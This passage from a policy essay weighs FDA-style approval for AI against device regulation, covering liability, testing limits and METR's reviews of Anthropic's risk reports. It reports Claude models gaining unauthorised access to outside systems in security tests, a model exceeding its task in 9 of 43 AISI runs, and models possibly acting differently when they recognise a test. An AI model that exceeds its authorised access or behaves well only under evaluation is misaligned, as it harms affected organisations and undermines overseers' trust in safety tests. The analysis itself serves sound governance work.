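3. AI systems resemble devices in the ways that make evidence matter.
4. Nothing else, such as lawsuits or monitoring after sale, makes up for the missing evidence.

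Approval files, recalls and reclassifications of medical devices are evidence about the link between proof and harm. They cannot show whether AI resembles devices or whether something else would make up for missing proof, because both depend on facts about AI that differ from one system to another.

A diagnostic tool that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, software that ranks job applicants, and a frontier model that can write code or advise on chemistry are all high-risk in the general sense that their failure could cause serious harm. The AI Act's definition of high-risk, however, does not automatically cover the frontier model.

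| | Diagnostic tool | Hiring system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know how it can fail | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |
| Victims can sue and be paid | Usually | Yes, but few know they were harmed | Not after a catastrophe |
| The maker can withdraw it | Yes | Yes | Not if the weights are public |
| Someone notices and traces harm | Sometimes | Only with data on all applicants | Often, if someone searches the logs |
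| A valid test exists | Yes | For discrimination, less so for accuracy | For some dangerous abilities, not for overall safety |

### Known and unknown failures

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes approval work and points out that drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so reviewers look for liver damage, and researchers have decades of data on how often it happens.

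The X-ray tool can similarly miss a collapsed lung or report one that is not there, and a hospital can count both errors. Hiring software can favour one group over another, or pick people who turn out to be bad at the job. Employers had both problems with written tests long before AI, although the cause can be harder to find in a learned model. Such a model may mark down women even without any record of applicants' sex, because it marks down gaps in employment, which are more common among women.

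A frontier model does thousands of tasks, and its users keep finding new ones. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities, from "radical uncertainty", where people cannot list all the possible events. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, to the stress tests that financial regulators use. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis, but none of the scenarios included a large enough fall in house prices.

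A "least burdensome" rule like the FDA's would be risky for high-risk AI systems. A regulator that had to name each issue before asking for data could not easily ask for open-ended testing, the kind most likely to reveal an unforeseen failure. Rogers also found that lighter review seemed safer for older types of device, though the age thresholds were very uncertain. That is another reason for caution with a technology as young as AI.

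### Lawsuits and the size of the harm

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) seems too broad in arguing that criminal law and injury suits will prove "no match" for the problems that complex algorithms raise. If an AI product misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray, the patient knows about the injury and can find out which hospital and product were involved, and 510(k) clearance does not block most suits. The main difficulty is that a doctor usually looked at the X-ray too, so the maker can blame the doctor.

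Rejected job applicants often don't know that software made the decision, let alone that it discriminated. The probability that victims sue in Shavell's formula is therefore low. But one product may screen applicants for many employers, so the suits that go ahead can be large. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California in 2024 allowed a rejected applicant's discrimination claims against a maker of screening software to proceed. The next year, the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim.

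The developer of a frontier model can afford to pay damages if bad advice injures one user, but it may not be able to if the model causes a catastrophe. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and cuts the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The measure is worth buying because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But a developer that could pay at most $150 billion would save only $750 million in expected damages, even if every victim sued and won, so liability alone gives it no reason to buy the measure. Shavell's start-up had the same problem with a faulty device, but a catastrophe can create it even for a very rich company.

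### Withdrawing a faulty product

Software is much easier to replace than an implanted wire like the Sprint Fidelis lead. The maker of the X-ray tool can restore last month's version overnight. An employer can switch off the ranking software and reconsider the applicants it rejected, though the job may be filled by then. This is a good reason to require less proof before sale for these products than for an implant, as long as somebody notices the fault.

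A developer can also switch off a frontier model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights have been published or stolen, because others may have copies. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with a drug that fails its trials, which sits on a shelf with little risk that anyone will obtain and use it. They ask whether some large training runs, or the data centres that hold the models, should need a regulator's approval before there is any product to sell.

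Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so approval before sale would have come too late to prevent it.

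### Noticing harm and tracing it

A collapsed lung that software misses usually becomes apparent when the patient gets worse. The hospital must still connect the mistake to the software, and one hospital may see too few cases to find a pattern. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) proposes that makers disclose more about medical algorithms so that hospitals and insurers can also evaluate them, supplementing the FDA's review with feedback from actual use.

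Hiring software presents the opposite problem, because the pattern is easy to find but no individual can see it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to a large employer, and the software selects 200 of the men and 140 of the women for interviews. At the men's rate, about 60 more women would have been interviewed. But 860 women and 800 men received the same rejection email, and none of them can tell whether the software was unfair. Anyone with the totals can see that the women's selection rate is 70 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. A duty to report those totals would cost very little and reveal most of what an outsider needs to know about this fault.

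Frontier developers can have far better records than any device maker. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan had flagged. The search found no further incident as serious.

However, records help only if someone searches them properly. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another problem that Anthropic was slow to find. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on chats with contractors. The lapse is not evidence that anyone got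 such help, but it suggests that a developer with excellent records can take eleven months to notice that a safeguard is off. For a model with public weights, there may be no central records to search.

### Whether a valid test exists

The case for requiring proof of safety before release is stronger when a product's failures are unfamiliar, its victims can't collect damages, or its harm goes unnoticed. But the requirement helps only if a test can show whether the product is safe.

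Stored images are enough to test the X-ray tool, provided they come from the kinds of hospital that will use it. Testing hiring software for discrimination is even easier, since the tester can submit the same application under different names and compare the scores. Testing whether the software picks good workers is harder, because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done. An employer could find out by interviewing and hiring some applicants at random, but few would want to.

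Tests of frontier models can reveal dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge: to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models were off, so ordinary customers should not expect the same rate.

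If all 43 runs had gone well, the result would have proved much less. By the same rule of thumb that applies to implant trials, the true rate of such behaviour could still have been as high as 7 percent. Developers have an advantage over implant makers, because they can run a million tests without recruiting patients. But even if all million tests went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million. If people then used the model a billion times, there could be 3,000 failures.

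Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A metal hip wears the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model may respond differently when its instructions look like a test. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage good behaviour in tests that does not continue after release. Companies also report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training improved the behaviour or just taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

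### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

No single test can establish that a frontier model is safe, so developers have to argue that it is safe from several kinds of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. In February, the company had called the risk very low.

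The argument has eight main claims. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. If they do, it thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Other claims cover less severe misalignment and the possibility that someone created misalignment deliberately. Anthropic lists weaknesses in its case. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and larger models may suddenly have different abilities.

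Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

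The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating itself, because that reason weakens with each more capable model. An insulin pump might be safe only because its motor is too weak to deliver a fatal dose. The weak motor is good evidence that this pump is safe, but not that a later pump with a stronger motor would be. Under the 510(k) route, the maker might still cite the old pump as a predicate. A frontier developer would make the same mistake if it cited its last model's good record as evidence that a more capable model is safe.

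Even if a regulator agreed with METR on every point, its decision about these models would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer had to provide reasonable assurance of safety, as a PMA applicant does, the regulator could refuse approval because the evidence was inadequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, which puts the burden on the government, it could not stop the models.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

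METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November, which concern the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

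The secrecy may be justified, because publishing the evidence might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But assurance requires evidence that others can check, and outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgement. Patients are in a similar position with a 510(k) device whose test results never became public. The FDA, though, can demand the data and refuse to clear the device, while METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it.

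An outside reviewer can still improve a developer's case without the power to block a release. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An FDA reviewer's letter has much the same purpose, but a device maker has to satisfy the reviewer before it can sell the device.

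### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Tutt wanted a federal agency with that kind of veto. It would sort algorithms into classes by how complex and dangerous they are, and keep some off the market until their developers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. It could also require disclosure and restrict how people use an algorithm. This is close to the system Congress created for devices in 1976. That system already covers the X-ray tool and would suit hiring software fairly well, because both have a definite purpose and can be tested against it.

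The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes regulating foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, the way the FDA regulates high-risk devices. Developers would have to prove safety at a series of approval gates, and oversight would continue after release. It also draws on the FDA's practice of approving test protocols in advance, which would prevent developers from choosing a test after seeing its results.

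The value of these gates depends on the quality of the tests behind them. The institute later reviewed the research on evaluating foundation models and interviewed developers, evaluators and academics. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, it concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot by themselves establish the safety of products built on these models. Passing an approval gate would therefore give less assurance than a good PMA trial gives for an implant, though this does not defeat the case for such gates.

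The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds the FDA most instructive for how it produces information. By requiring companies to study their products, the agency helped build a field of expertise on how drugs work and fail. On this view, an AI regulator could be worth having even before it knew enough to judge well which models to approve. AI Now also warns that such an agency could reduce safety to "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture it.

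Several papers from libertarian and free-market groups, including the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, oppose approval altogether. Carpenter and Ezell summarise much of their argument as a claim that self-regulation, duties of care and injury suits could control the harm instead. They answer that medicine uses approval alongside injury suits and professional standards, so having one tool is no argument against using another. That is correct, but *Riegel* shows that approval can also take away the right to sue, and a new AI law would have to specify whether approval did so.

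Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval is the best policy. They define approval as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that the two strengthen each other. A company that needs approval will run its tests the way the regulator wants. It also has a reason to behave well afterward, because it will need approval for its next product. They then identify several ways frontier AI fits this system badly.

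One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so regulators can pool thousands of patients' results. But a developer or customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to tools that let it do more, and nobody has settled how much change makes it a new product. The FDA already uses change control plans to handle AI updates, but these work only if the maker can specify the changes in advance. METR (2026) suggested another approach in a June progress report, which found it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to judge each model at release. A regulator that did this would approve the company's practices instead of its product.

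Regulators also need to see what companies are doing. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who can follow hundreds of measures for each bank every quarter. AI developers face no comparable monitoring, and their own documentation is patchy. Enforcement is also difficult because a small or foreign laboratory might develop a model without telling anyone. Regulators could probably detect the training of a frontier model through data centres because it takes so much computing power, but detection would become less reliable if equally capable models could be trained with less.

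They worry most about enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Neither concern applies much to the X-ray tool. To enforce rules on hiring software, a regulator would mainly have to find out which employers use it.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. In 1906, Congress gave the federal government power to act against drugs already on sale, but not to block them beforehand. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Methods for testing drugs developed over the same period, partly in response to regulators' demands. AI testing might develop in the same way, starting with requirements to register models and report incidents. But crises drove much of the progress in drug law, and a regulator cannot plan to learn from the worst failures of a frontier model because, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge,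 it may be hard to recover from them.

### How much evidence a government needs before it regulates

The government bears the burden of justifying a rule, and makers bear the burden of justifying their products. Congress met its burden for medical devices in 1976, and makers have since had to meet theirs for each device. A person can consistently want strong evidence before Congress passes an AI law and want that law to require strong evidence from developers. People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy are usually talking about the government's burden, although the phrase sounds like a demand for better-tested products.

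*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. It notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper accepts that good policy needs evidence, and concludes that AI regulation should aim first to obtain it. It lists 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks.

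*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) puts more emphasis on basing rules on evidence, but it counts modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. The report notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It also recommends more transparency from developers, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting adverse events.

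Both sides want laws that produce evidence, and neither wants to wait for a catastrophe. Their main difference is that Casper and colleagues worry more that companies will use uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that governments will adopt rules that don't match the risks.

Much of the remaining disagreement goes away if the government's burden of proof depends on the rule. A government should have strong evidence before it bans a model, because a ban could deprive people of something valuable. It should need less evidence to make developers report their test results, because reporting does little harm if the risk turns out to be small. Requiring equally strong evidence for both would be circular. Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models, so the government would have to prove that a risk was serious before it could ask for the data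 that might prove it. In a similar argument about outside evaluators, Cotra says companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, so producing and publishing evidence is more urgent.

The least burdensome clauses never created this circle for devices, because the maker still had to prove its case before sale.
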